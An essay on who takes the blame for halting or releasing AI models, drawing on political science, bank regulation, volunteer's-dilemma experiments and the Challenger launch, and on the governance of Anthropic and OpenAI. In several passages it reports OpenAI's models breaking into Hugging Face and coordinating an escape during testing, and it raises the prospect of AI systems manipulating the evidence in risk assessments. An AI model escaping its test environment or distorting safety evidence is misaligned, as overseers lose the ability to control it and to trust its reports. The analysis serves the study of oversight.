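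Under Ellis's strict definition, a lightning rod must draw criticism away from the president as well as attract it. He examined at least eight officials, from Dean Acheson under Harry Truman to James Watt under Ronald Reagan. According to a review of his book *Presidential Lightning Rods*, only Nixon, as Dwight Eisenhower's vice president, and Ezra Taft Benson, Eisenhower's agriculture secretary, fully met the definition. Many other officials were unpopular but did not make the president less unpopular.

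Ellis also warns that the metaphor suggests the president planned this, when he may not have. Critics choose targets for their own reasons. Farm-state politicians who disliked lower crop subsidies could attack Benson more safely than a popular president, whatever Eisenhower intended.

Eisenhower kept Benson for all eight years of his presidency. An appointee who serves as a lightning rod is useful for as long as they stay, whereas a leader can dismiss a sacrificial appointee only once. A chief executive who expects steady complaints about delayed models therefore has a selfish reason to keep an unpopular head of safety, which gives that person some freedom to order halts. But Herring was writing about minor defeats, which may include a delayed launch but not deaths caused by a missed halt.

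### Sending a subordinate to tell the lie

*The Face of the Problem*, by Croco, McDonald and Turitto, uses two survey experiments to test whether a subordinate can protect a leader whose administration has lied. All respondents read about a policy decision, but only some learned that it involved a lie, so the researchers could measure how much the lie lowered approval. The public face of the lie was the leader for half the respondents and a subordinate for the other half.

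The first experiment used a real case, the US government's separation of migrant children from their parents at the Mexican border in 2018. The Trump administration claimed that only Congress could stop the separations, but about a week later Trump stopped them himself with an executive order. When respondents read about Trump making the claim, approval of his handling of the matter fell by nearly nine points. When they read about his Secretary of Homeland Security, Kirstjen Nielsen, making it, the drop was too small to be statistically significant.

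In the second experiment, the administration of a fictional Pennsylvania mayor lied about whether it could pay for a school lunch programme. The mayor lost 22 points when he was the public face of the lie and about half as many when the city manager was.

The effects on overall job approval were less striking. Trump's approval did not change in any version, which Croco and colleagues attribute to how much people already knew about him. The mayor's approval fell, but by less when the city manager was involved. By the same reasoning, a single episode would do less harm to the general reputation of a famous AI company head than to that of an obscure one.

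These results look more favourable to leaders than those of Garofalo and Rott's spokesperson experiment, where the messenger gave the dictator little protection. Recipients in that game knew the dictator had chosen the split, whereas respondents who read about Nielsen had to work out how much of the responsibility was Trump's.

A leader who openly blames someone else may do worse than one who accepts responsibility. *Pass the buck or the buck stops here?* (Miller and Reeves, 2021) compared the two responses in survey experiments about invented and real crises. Elected executives who accepted responsibility kept more public support than those who shifted it to others, because accepting it improved people's opinion of them as leaders.

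The two studies are compatible, because Trump did not have to accuse Nielsen of anything when she spoke in his place, whereas the executives in the other study had to blame someone. A company might therefore gain by letting its head of safety explain a controversial release, but lose by blaming that person when the release goes wrong. Neither study tested a dismissal, which might look like either an evasion or a sign that the leader is taking the failure seriously. Accepting responsibility is also less risky in a survey than in a company facing lawsuits, where a chief executive's admission could become evidence.

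### Security chiefs and the mismatch of blame and power

Corporate security chiefs face a problem that a head of AI safety would recognise. They answer for a company's defences against hackers, but other executives usually decide when products ship and how much to spend on protecting them. Security vendors publish many surveys about this, but they have an interest in the results. Academic research is scarcer and mostly relies on interviews.

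In *CISOs and organisational culture* (2013), Debi Ashenden and Angela Sasse found that the security chiefs they interviewed struggled for credibility, partly because they seemed to lack power and partly because they were unsure of their role. Joseph Da Silva and Rikke Bjerg Jensen interviewed 15 security chiefs and six other senior leaders for *Cyber security is a dark art* (2022). They describe the security chief's position as precarious and compare the chief to a soothsayer who interprets a threat that colleagues find frightening and obscure.

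Rajiv Banker and Cecilia Feng (2019) studied how security breaches affect turnover among chief information officers, who run a company's computer systems and generally have more authority than security chiefs. Breaches caused by deficient systems raised the officer's likelihood of leaving by 72%, but breaches caused by fraud or human error had no such effect. Companies apparently distinguish failures the officer could have prevented from other failures, which is closer to accountability than to scapegoating. Security chiefs with less control over the systems may not get the same treatment.

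Written warnings can be used against the person who gives them. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued the software company SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, for allegedly misleading investors about the company's security. The commission cited Brown's internal warnings about weak defences as evidence that he knew the public statements were wrong. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024, and the commission dropped the rest in 2025. A safety chief could conclude that warning colleagues is dangerous for someone who lacks the power to correct what the company tells the public.

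### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on someone with little control without anyone planning it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people blame a human operator for the behavior of an automated system that the operator barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's version, the human absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

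Elish's examples include the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to take over at high altitude with unreliable instruments. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious errors, but Elish argues that such errors are likely when a design leaves people to monitor automation for hours and returns control to them at the worst moment.

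Her argument rests on case studies, but an experiment supports part of it. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of the car. When only one made a mistake, people mainly blamed that one. When both did, people blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have.

An engineer who watches an AI system during a test risks becoming a moral crumple zone if the system acts faster than anyone can read its logs. A senior officer could face the same risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) anticipates that AI systems may one day do much of the research behind risk assessments and may be able to manipulate the evidence, and it recommends very high standards of proof in that case. An officer who approved such an assessment would be answering for work that no human had fully checked.

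To solve this, the officer needs a slower process, an independent check on the evidence, and permission to refuse approval simply because the evidence is impossible to verify. More training would not solve it.

### Two safety chiefs with the same power

Even an officer with good evidence and a clear power to halt may hesitate if using it endangers their job. Suppose two companies give their safety chiefs identical written powers to halt any model. At one company, the chief executive can dismiss the safety chief at will. At the other, the safety chief has a four-year term and reports to the board, which can end the term early only for misconduct or serious neglect. Suppose also that each chief wants only to keep the job, and that their chances of losing it are as follows:

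| Event | Chief dismissible at will | Chief with a fixed term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A halt that proves unnecessary | 50% | 5% |
| A halt that proves right | 10% | 0% |
| A missed halt | 90% | 50% |

The figures are invented, but the pattern is plausible. A chief executive whose launch was halted may be angry even if the halt was right, and both companies will want someone to blame after a disaster.

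Each chief then compares the risk of halting with the risk of letting the model run. Weak evidence might be a single odd test result that leaves a 3% chance of danger. Moderate evidence might be several failed tests whose cause is disputed, with a 20% chance. Strong evidence might be repeated escapes from a test environment, with an 80% chance.

| Evidence | Chief dismissible at will: risk of dismissal | Chief with a fixed term: risk of dismissal |
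| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 49% after a halt, 3% without one | 5% after a halt, 1.5% without one |
| Moderate | 42% after a halt, 18% without one | 4% after a halt, 10% without one |
| Strong | 18% after a halt, 72% without one | 1% after a halt, 40% without one |

The chief who can be dismissed at will halts the model only if the chance of danger is above 38%, while the chief with a fixed term halts it above 9%. Both halt on strong evidence. Neither halts on weak evidence, and a public with the 5% threshold from the earlier example would agree with them. On moderate evidence, only the chief with a fixed term halts the model. Someone who compared only the two companies' written powers would miss this difference.

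A chief who can be dismissed at will does halt when the danger is obvious, for fear of being blamed for a disaster. This fear weakens if the harm takes time to appear. If the chief has only a one-in-three chance of still being in the job by then, the threshold for halting rises to about 71%.

In the moderate case, it is safer for the safety chief to send the evidence to the chief executive in writing and ask for a decision. The warning is then on record, so the chief executive will find it harder to blame the safety chief later. A company could make this a rule by requiring the chief executive to give written reasons whenever a launch goes ahead despite a warning.

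A fixed term can also make a safety chief too cautious. If an unnecessary halt carried only a 1% risk of dismissal, the chief would halt at a 2% chance of danger and stop harmless models that the public would want. Even with a fixed term, executives can cut the chief's staff or leave the chief out of meetings, and a chief who owns shares in the company loses money when a halt lowers their value.

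### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's policy requires the company to have a Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff who oversees how it manages catastrophic risk. In the version in force since July 2026, the officer's duties include:

- approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models
- reviewing major contracts for consistency with the policy
- overseeing whether the policy has enough resources
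- deciding how to interpret the policy

Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a risk report on its models. The officer and the chief executive give it final approval and together make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on the plans that depend on it. If both must approve, the officer presumably has something close to a veto over those plans. But the policy contains no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them, and it gives the officer no fixed term and no protection against dismissal.

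The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the decision after the officer and the chief executive have made it. But they must approve the report themselves if the decision rests largely on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk competitors already create. This exception is sensible, since "others are doing it anyway" is an easy argument for a company to accept. The trust can also ask for an outside review of a risk report, and in April Anthropic (2026) gave it the power to approve the reviewers. Staff can take complaints about the officer to a member of the board.

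In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, one of its co-founders. A co-founder is a poor choice for someone to take the blame, because dismissing one is difficult and reflects badly on the other founders. He would also be hard for a chief executive to ignore. But a founder has more money and personal history tied up in the company than a hired manager does, and so has more to lose from a halt.

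Changes to the policy have probably left the officer more exposed to blame. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the first version committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. An officer could then order a pause by citing the rule. The February 2026 version dropped that unilateral commitment, on the grounds that a pause by one careful developer could leave the least careful ones to set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, and says it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. In most cases, though, an officer who wants a pause now has to argue for it as a matter of judgement, and will be held responsible if it turns out to be unnecessary.

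### OpenAI's head of safety and the Preparedness dispute

OpenAI's rules give safety staff less formal power. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive "or a person designated by them" makes all final decisions, including whether to deploy a model and accept the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without it, since the group has no power to "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework, so some of these details may have changed.

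Neither the head of safety nor the head of preparedness has an express power to halt a model under these rules. The head of preparedness leads the technical work to track and assess dangerous capabilities, according to a job listing described in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). Under OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework, both officials may propose changes to the framework. Their influence over a launch depends on whether the chief executive accepts their advice or designates one of them to decide. A head of safety designated to decide could be a genuine accountable officer, but the chief executive could take the decision back after an unwelcome answer.

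One advantage of this arrangement is that the person with the final say also has the most power in the company, so the same person holds the authority and takes the blame. It can also produce halts, as when OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's own models had broken into Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The Next Web had first published its article without asking OpenAI for comment, and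 conceded that it should have asked.

In both accounts, senior staff within existing teams are responsible for separate areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The accounts differ on whether those people still form a Preparedness team.

The Next Web gives arguments for and against dividing the work among product teams. Doing so may leave no team with a complete view, and it puts the experts inside the teams that build the products. But a central team can end up filing warnings that nobody acts on, and specialists who work beside the engineers may notice problems sooner. The framework had already given the final decision to the chief executive, so the outlet overstates the old team's role when it argues that a named team used to decide on critical dangers. If all the specialists report to Jain, one person is now responsible for assessing danger, which could make responsibility clearer than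 before.

OpenAI slowed work on its next model in August, soon after the team's reported break-up. The Next Web notes that this order of events does not show a link between the two. OpenAI did not say who decided on the slowdown.

Turnover is better documented than motive. Dylan Scandinaro ran preparedness for about five months before moving to work on AI systems that improve themselves. Jain's predecessor as head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July. Earlier, in April 2025, Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that only two of the five staff experts on the original Safety and Security Committee still had the same or similar jobs at the company. None of this shows that OpenAI removed anyone for wanting a halt. But a safety chief who expects to serve for months has less reason to worry about harm that may take years to appear.

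The board could protect the head of safety. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, who has evaluated frontier models for the US government, to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. He will also attend meetings of the corporation's board as a non-voting observer. A head of safety who could take a disagreement directly to the Safety and Security Committee would have some of the security of the chief with a fixed term.

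### Named owners in British banks

Despite these suspicions, a good argument for naming an officer is that someone who knows a decision is theirs may act sooner than a committee whose members wait for each other. Britain adopted that idea for its banks after the financial crisis. In 2013 a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers were not punished for problems they could not see, and so "promptly donned the blindfolds". When they could not plead ignorance, they said that everyone had taken part in the decision.

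The Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016, is meant to close both escape routes. A bank must give regulators a written statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can punish the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Before the regime began, the government dropped a plan to make managers prove they had taken such steps, so the regulator must prove they did not.

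In terms of the earlier model, the regime raises *M*, the blame for a missed halt, without raising *F*, the blame for an unnecessary one. It also makes ignorance less useful, because looking for problems is one of the reasonable steps. The chief executive is a senior manager too, so appointing a subordinate does not remove the chief executive's duty.

The evidence that the regime works is encouraging but weak. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run it, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. But the firms were answering their own regulator, and the survey did not measure whether named managers stopped risky projects sooner than committees did.

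The British bank TSB is a useful check because someone should have stopped its launch of a new computer system. In April 2018, two years after the regime began, TSB moved its customers to the system, which failed at once. Many customers could not use their accounts, and the bank did not return to normal until December. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. The following year the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to ensure that the bank had properly checked whether its main supplier was ready.

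Personal responsibility had not been enough to stop the launch. Abarca had real authority over the project, so he was not simply a scapegoat, but the board had also approved the launch, and regulators did not fine the chief executive. A similar law for AI companies would probably do the most good if it made the chief executive accountable alongside the head of safety and treated refusing to fund tests or hear their results as a failure to take reasonable steps.

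## Sign-off by several people

Carlos Abarca and TSB's board both approved the bank's failed computer launch, so several people could have stopped it, but none did. Companies often ask for several signatures to avoid relying on one person's judgement. Extra reviewers may catch dangers that a single reviewer would miss, but they also make it harder to say who let a dangerous system through. Whether they make a halt more likely depends largely on whether everyone must agree to release the system or to halt it.

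### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands". Many officials contribute to a government's decisions in many ways, so it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the results.

Thompson rejected two common ways of assigning responsibility. One is to hold whoever is at the top responsible, which often produces a leader who accepts responsibility but suffers no consequences. The other is to hold the whole organisation responsible, which treats a clerk who gave a warning like the manager who ignored it. He preferred to ask whether each person's acts or omissions contributed to the harm, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. On this view, a person is not less responsible just because more people took part, although they can often expect less blame.

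OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face shows how many decisions can precede a single failure. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI staff chose how to test an unreleased model and how closely to supervise it. They also decided what to do after discovering models coordinating an escape, and how soon to resume testing. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026), a paper on who controls frontier AI, reports that engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. If different people made each decision, each could truthfully say that they saw only part of the problem. Thompson would still ask whether the engineers who saw the traffic in May could reasonably have found out more.

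### Two rules that look alike

A requirement that three senior reviewers agree can mean two opposite things. Under a single-veto rule, all three must approve a release, so one refusal halts the system. Under a unanimous-halt rule, all three must agree to halt the system, so one refusal lets it go ahead. Both rules can involve the same reviewers and similar forms.

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared organisations in which a project needs approval at every level with organisations in which any one unit can approve it. Requiring every approval lets fewer bad projects through but rejects more good ones. The political scientist C. F. Larry Heimann applied similar reasoning to NASA in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993). He distinguished between launching an unsafe shuttle and holding back a safe one, and showed that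 a structure that guards against one error can make the other more likely.

Suppose three reviewers judge independently, and each misses a danger 30% of the time and raises a false alarm about a safe system 10% of the time. Under a single-veto rule, a dangerous system gets through only if all three miss the danger, which happens 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). A safe system gets through only if none of them raises a false alarm, which happens 72.9% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so the panel stops 27.1% of safe systems. Under a unanimous-halt rule, all three must notice the danger, so the panel halts only 34.3% of dangerous systems (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

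The last two columns of the table give the public's average loss per system if 10% or 1% of systems are dangerous. As before, an unnecessary halt causes a loss of 1 unit and a missed halt causes a loss of 19.

| Rule | Chance of releasing a dangerous system | Chance of stopping a safe one | Loss if 10% are dangerous | Loss if 1% are dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer decides | 30% | 10% | 0.66 | 0.16 |
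| Any of three can veto a release | 2.7% | 27.1% | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Two of three decide | 21.6% | 2.8% | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| All three must agree to a halt | 65.7% | 0.1% | 1.25 | 0.13 |

When 10% of systems are dangerous, the single-veto rule is best for the public, and the unanimous-halt rule is worse than relying on one reviewer. When 1% are dangerous, the single-veto rule is the worst of the four because it stops so many harmless systems. A majority vote is better than the single-veto rule when fewer than about 6% of systems are dangerous. A company could therefore reasonably use single vetoes for its most capable models and a majority vote for minor updates.

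Larger panels strengthen these effects. A panel of ten would stop 65% of safe systems if any one reviewer could halt a system, but fewer than 3% of dangerous ones if all ten had to agree to halt it.

#### When reviewers share the same evidence

These figures assume that the reviewers make independent mistakes, but people who read the same test results tend to miss the same things. Suppose the tests fail to reveal the danger in 20 of every 100 dangerous systems, so every reviewer misses it. In the other 80, each reviewer independently misses the danger 12.5% of the time. Each reviewer still misses 30% overall, but all three miss the danger in about 20% of dangerous systems instead of 2.7%. Adding a fourth or a tenth reviewer would hardly help, because they would read the same test results.

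#### How each rule spreads the blame

Reviewers also consider who will take the blame. Under a single-veto rule, the only reviewer to veto a release takes all the blame if the halt was unnecessary, but a reviewer who approves it shares the blame if a halt was needed. For a reviewer who cares only about blame, having three signatories raises the earlier 5% threshold to about 14%, and having ten raises it to about 34%.

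A unanimous-halt rule can have the opposite effect on the last person to decide. If two reviewers have already asked for a halt, the third can share the blame for halting or take all the blame for refusing, so the third reviewer's threshold for halting falls to about 1.7%. This happens only if someone records the refusal. If the halt fails and nobody records who withheld support, only the person who proposed the halt stands out. Secret or informal polling therefore suits panel members who fear blame for missed halts, while a written vote leaves them much more exposed to it.

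### Waiting for someone else to act

Even when everyone wants a halt, each person may leave it to someone else to call one. Economists and sociologists study this as the volunteer's dilemma, a game in which everyone benefits if one person makes a sacrifice, and a second person's sacrifice adds nothing.

Suppose *n* people can each halt a system alone. A halt is worth *b* to each of them because it prevents a disaster. Whoever orders it also suffers a harm *c*, such as the anger of colleagues, which is smaller than *b*. Let *w* be the chance that a given person waits.

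Someone who acts gets *b* − *c*. Someone who waits gets *b* if at least one of the other *n* − 1 people acts, and nothing otherwise. If both choices are equally good, then:

*b* − *c* = *b* × (1 − *w*^(*n*−1))

This simplifies to *w*^(*n*−1) = *c*/*b*, so the chance that any one person waits is (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)). Nobody acts if all *n* people wait, which has a probability of *w*^*n*, or:

(*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1))

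The table shows the results when acting costs 30% of what the halt is worth to each person.

| People who can halt | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 70% | 9% |
| 5 | 26% | 22% |
| 10 | 13% | 26% |

In this equilibrium, each person acts less often in a larger group and, more surprisingly, the group as a whole is also less likely to act. Each person faces a 30% chance that all the others will wait, however many others there are. When they do, nobody acts unless that person does, which becomes less likely as the group grows.

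*Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) points out that the game also has equilibria in which exactly one person acts and everyone else waits. A company can agree on who that person is, which strangers choosing at the same moment can't do. If everyone knows that the engineer on duty must halt a test after an escape, that engineer can't reasonably wait for a colleague to do it. Other people can keep the power to halt as a backup.

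#### What people do in experiments

Experiments mostly support the prediction about individuals and contradict the one about groups, according to a summary in *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025). *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) tested groups of two to 12 people over 20 rounds. Each person volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted, but it became rarer for nobody to volunteer. Goeree and colleagues explain this with a model in which people's choices are partly random. If ten people each act 20% of the time, the chance that nobody acts is about 11%.

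Kopányi-Peuker's experiment used groups of up to about 100 people. The 648 participants, in Amsterdam and Valencia, each played once. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one member volunteered, and volunteering cost either €5 or €8.

| Group size | Volunteers at a cost of €5: predicted and observed | Volunteers at a cost of €8: predicted and observed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 29% and 31% | 11% and 20% |
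| 15 | 5% and 20% | 2% and 11% |
| 39 | 2% and 23% | 0.6% and 23% |
| About 100 | 0.7% and 21% | 0.2% and 18% |

Of the groups of three, 67% had a volunteer when volunteering cost €5 and 41% when it cost €8. All 16 larger groups had at least one. The theory had predicted that about half of the groups of 15 would have no volunteer at €5, and almost four-fifths at €8. There was only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost, so the results for those sizes are better evidence about individuals than about groups.

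The best-known experiment on bystanders, run by John Darley and Bibb Latané in 1968, fits the same pattern. Participants overheard what sounded like a seizure on an intercom. Of those who thought nobody else was listening, 85% reported it before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. The other listeners were not real, so the study can't show how often a real group would have helped. But if five people each acted independently 31% of the time, at least one would help in 84% of cases, almost exactly the rate for a person alone.

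Whether a group does better than one person seems to depend on how many of its members are willing to make a sacrifice. Campos-Mercade (2020), in *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, tested this by giving each participant €10 and a chance to pay €3 so that a recipient with nothing would get €5. Participants first made the choice alone, which identified those who were willing to pay. In later rounds, when most of the pool was willing, a recipient was more likely to get the money from one person than from a group of two or three. The reverse was true when most of the pool was unwilling. Willing people who knew that the others were unwilling did not wait for them to pay.

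Field experiments on bystanders are similarly divided. A group was more likely than one person to help in 48 of 80 studies, and less likely in the other 32. Campos-Mercade estimates that one person becomes more likely to help than a group once about 80% of people would help when alone.

The model behind this research gives a similar figure for the earlier example. When a person who acts loses the equivalent of 30% of the benefit, five people are less likely than one to order a halt only if more than about 78% of them would order it when alone. If only 10% would because they fear dismissal, one person fails to act 90% of the time and a group of five fails 59% of the time. An AI company may therefore gain from giving more people the power to halt if its staff are afraid to use it, but would do better to name one person for each decision if its staff are dependable.

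Groups may also act late. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma Explains the Bystander Effect*, Campos-Mercade let people choose when to help. They helped at once when alone and later in larger groups, although the recipient still got help sooner, on average, from larger groups. In another timed experiment, which Kopányi-Peuker describes, groups of three had two minutes in which one member could make an investment that benefited all three. About 84% of the groups succeeded, two-thirds of them at the last moment. Waiting that long does no harm in a laboratory, but if a model is copying itself out of a test environment, a group that waits may be too late to stop it.

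All these games assume that everyone agrees the action is worth taking. Members of a release panel may honestly disagree, and those who want to launch can pressure those who don't. The volunteer's dilemma leaves out that pressure, which was decisive in the 1986 decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped. NASA's procedures required contractors and several levels of managers to certify that the shuttle was ready. On paper, this let any one of them veto the launch, and one of them used that veto the evening before.

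Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, held a telephone conference with NASA managers that evening. Two of its engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued that the cold could stop the seals from closing in time. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous flight. Forecasters expected temperatures close to freezing.

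NASA's managers attacked the recommendation. George Hardy said he was "appalled" by it, though he added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. They also objected that seals had been damaged on a warm flight too, and that the engineers could not prove cold was the cause.

Thiokol asked for a few minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson repeated their case to four senior managers. Jerald Mason, the most senior, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers decided without polling the engineers, and Lund changed his position. Joseph Kilminster, another vice president, told NASA that Thiokol now recommended launching. NASA asked for the recommendation in writing, and Kilminster signed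 it. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had refused to sign and went on arguing for a delay.

Boisjoly later told the presidential commission investigating the accident that the engineers had been expected to prove the launch unsafe. Normally, the contractor had to show that it was safe. This reversal matters most when the evidence is incomplete. An engineer who sees a 30% chance of disaster can't certify that a launch is safe or prove that it is dangerous, so the shuttle flies unless proof of safety is required.

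Comparing all the earlier flights might have helped. The commission did this and found seal damage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F (19°C) or above. Nobody on the conference call had included the flights without damage. Everyone was looking at the same incomplete charts, so adding more people to the call would not have corrected the mistake.

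Mulloy and his superior at the Marshall Space Flight Center also did not report the objections to Arnold Aldrich and Jesse Moore, the officials above them in the launch chain who had the final say. Another contractor, Rockwell, said on the morning of the launch that it could not assure a safe flight because of ice on the launch pad. Aldrich treated this as a concern to weigh, not as a veto, and went ahead.

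Rosenbacke and colleagues use the final check before a rocket launch as a model for AI. The controllers poll each station in turn, and a single "no-go" stops the countdown, even if nobody else is persuaded. Thiokol's engineers, by contrast, had to persuade their own managers, who held the company's veto.

A veto is also weaker if its holder gives way under pressure. If each of the three reviewers in the earlier example withdrew half of their objections, each would let through 65% of dangerous systems instead of 30%, and the panel would let through 27% instead of 2.7%. A single reviewer who never withdrew an objection would let through 30%, so the panel would be only slightly better.

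Blame avoidance explains part of what happened. Because Hardy would not overrule the contractor, NASA needed Thiokol's agreement. Kilminster's signature let NASA's managers say that Thiokol had approved the launch, and Thiokol could say that its customer had wanted to fly. But the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers were mostly following their usual rules. Over several years, they and the engineers had come to accept seal damage as a normal risk because earlier flights had survived it. If she is right, clearer responsibility alone would not have stopped the launch, since most of those responsible thought the risk was acceptable.

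### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On 28 September 2026, about two months after disclosing the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI published guidelines for deciding whether a training run may start or continue. They apply to frontier reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards for successful results. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says the guidelines are early and will change with experience. 卜's Chinese-language article on the announcement, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, reports that OpenAI was still introducing them internally.

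The team behind a training run writes a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about the risk. Another team member writes a dissenting report on any flaws in the argument, with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond to this report. The case then goes to senior reviewers, including research heads or vice presidents, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The senior leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety case and the response to any incident, and this counts in performance reviews. A run also pauses automatically if certain alerts go unanswered.

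#### The safety case

Requiring a safety case puts the burden of proof back where it was before the Challenger conference. The team has to explain why the run is safe enough, and a reviewer can refuse to sign off because the explanation is weak, without proving that the model is dangerous. The case must cover how the team trains the model to behave well, confines it, and monitors it. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the argument, the company must start a prepared procedure to pause every run that relies on that argument.

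The written record also helps with the problem of many hands, because investigators can see what the team claimed and what the reviewers had in front of them when they signed off. According to 卜, internal oversight bodies such as the board's safety committee can read the cases, and auditors are to have enough access to check them.

But a duty to prove safety means little if nobody knows what would count as good proof. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that there is no known way, even in theory, to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under great pressure to continue, and a weak case could become a stamp of approval. Westover is criticising a proposal for outside auditors to review releases, and he also objects that blocking a release may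 come too late. OpenAI's guidelines avoid some of the timing problem because they apply during training. His doubt about proving safety still applies to them in full, and OpenAI partly concedes it by calling rigorous safety cases an aspiration.

#### The dissenting report

The dissenting report addresses two of the weaknesses described above. It makes objecting somebody's job, so the dissenter doesn't have to decide whether to spoil a colleague's launch or wait for someone else to do it. It may also turn up evidence that the safety case left out. In the example where tests missed the danger in 20 of 100 dangerous systems, a dissenter who found half of those dangers would cut the share that passed three reviewers from about 20% to 10%, while adding more reviewers of the original results would leave it at about 20%.

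However, the dissenter can't stop the run and may work closely with the people whose argument they are criticizing. Rosenbacke and colleagues would want a challenger whose pay and promotion don't depend on the decision going ahead, and a record of whether the decision-maker accepted, overruled or ignored the challenge. Dissent could also become routine. A reviewer who has read thirty dissenting reports, all followed by uneventful runs, may pay little attention to the next one.

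#### The separate vetoes

Under a single-veto rule, any senior reviewer can block approval alone. The head of safety doesn't have to persuade the chief scientist, and two enthusiastic research leaders can't outvote either of them. Each reviewer has more power than the Safety Advisory Group, which could only make recommendations.

Several reviewers still face the volunteer's dilemma. A research head with doubts may leave the veto to the head of safety, whose job it seems to be, while the head of safety may assume that the researchers would have spoken up if the technical evidence were bad. With three reviewers and the numbers from the earlier example, the theory predicts a 16% chance that nobody acts, though people in experiments usually do better than that. OpenAI could reduce the problem by requiring each reviewer to sign an approval and give reasons for their own area, so that silence would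 delay the run.

The reviewers also still face pressure from above. All of them work for the company, and some lead the research that the run is meant to advance. If the chief executive can replace someone who holds a veto, that person is in much the same position as Lund was when Mason spoke to him.

#### Performance reviews

Making one senior leader answer for the safety case is the most direct response to the problem of many hands. However many people contribute, that leader can expect a failure to halt a system when necessary to affect their career. The company also plans to investigate the causes of serious incidents and publish its findings, which should make it easier to trace a failure to a decision.

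But the same leader is probably also expected to finish the run on time, and a delay is visible at the next review, while harm may take years to appear. If incidents count against the leader, the leader also has an incentive to classify them as minor. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend judging whether the person disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, whatever the outcome. Under that standard, a leader who promptly reported an unexpected escape could get a better review than one whose run had no recorded incidents because nobody looked for them.

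#### Warnings from outside the review

The guidelines give vetoes to a few senior people, but the first person to notice a danger may be an engineer several levels below them. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees warned top executives by email that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The two employees, like Thiokol's engineers, had relevant evidence but no veto, and executives told them that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

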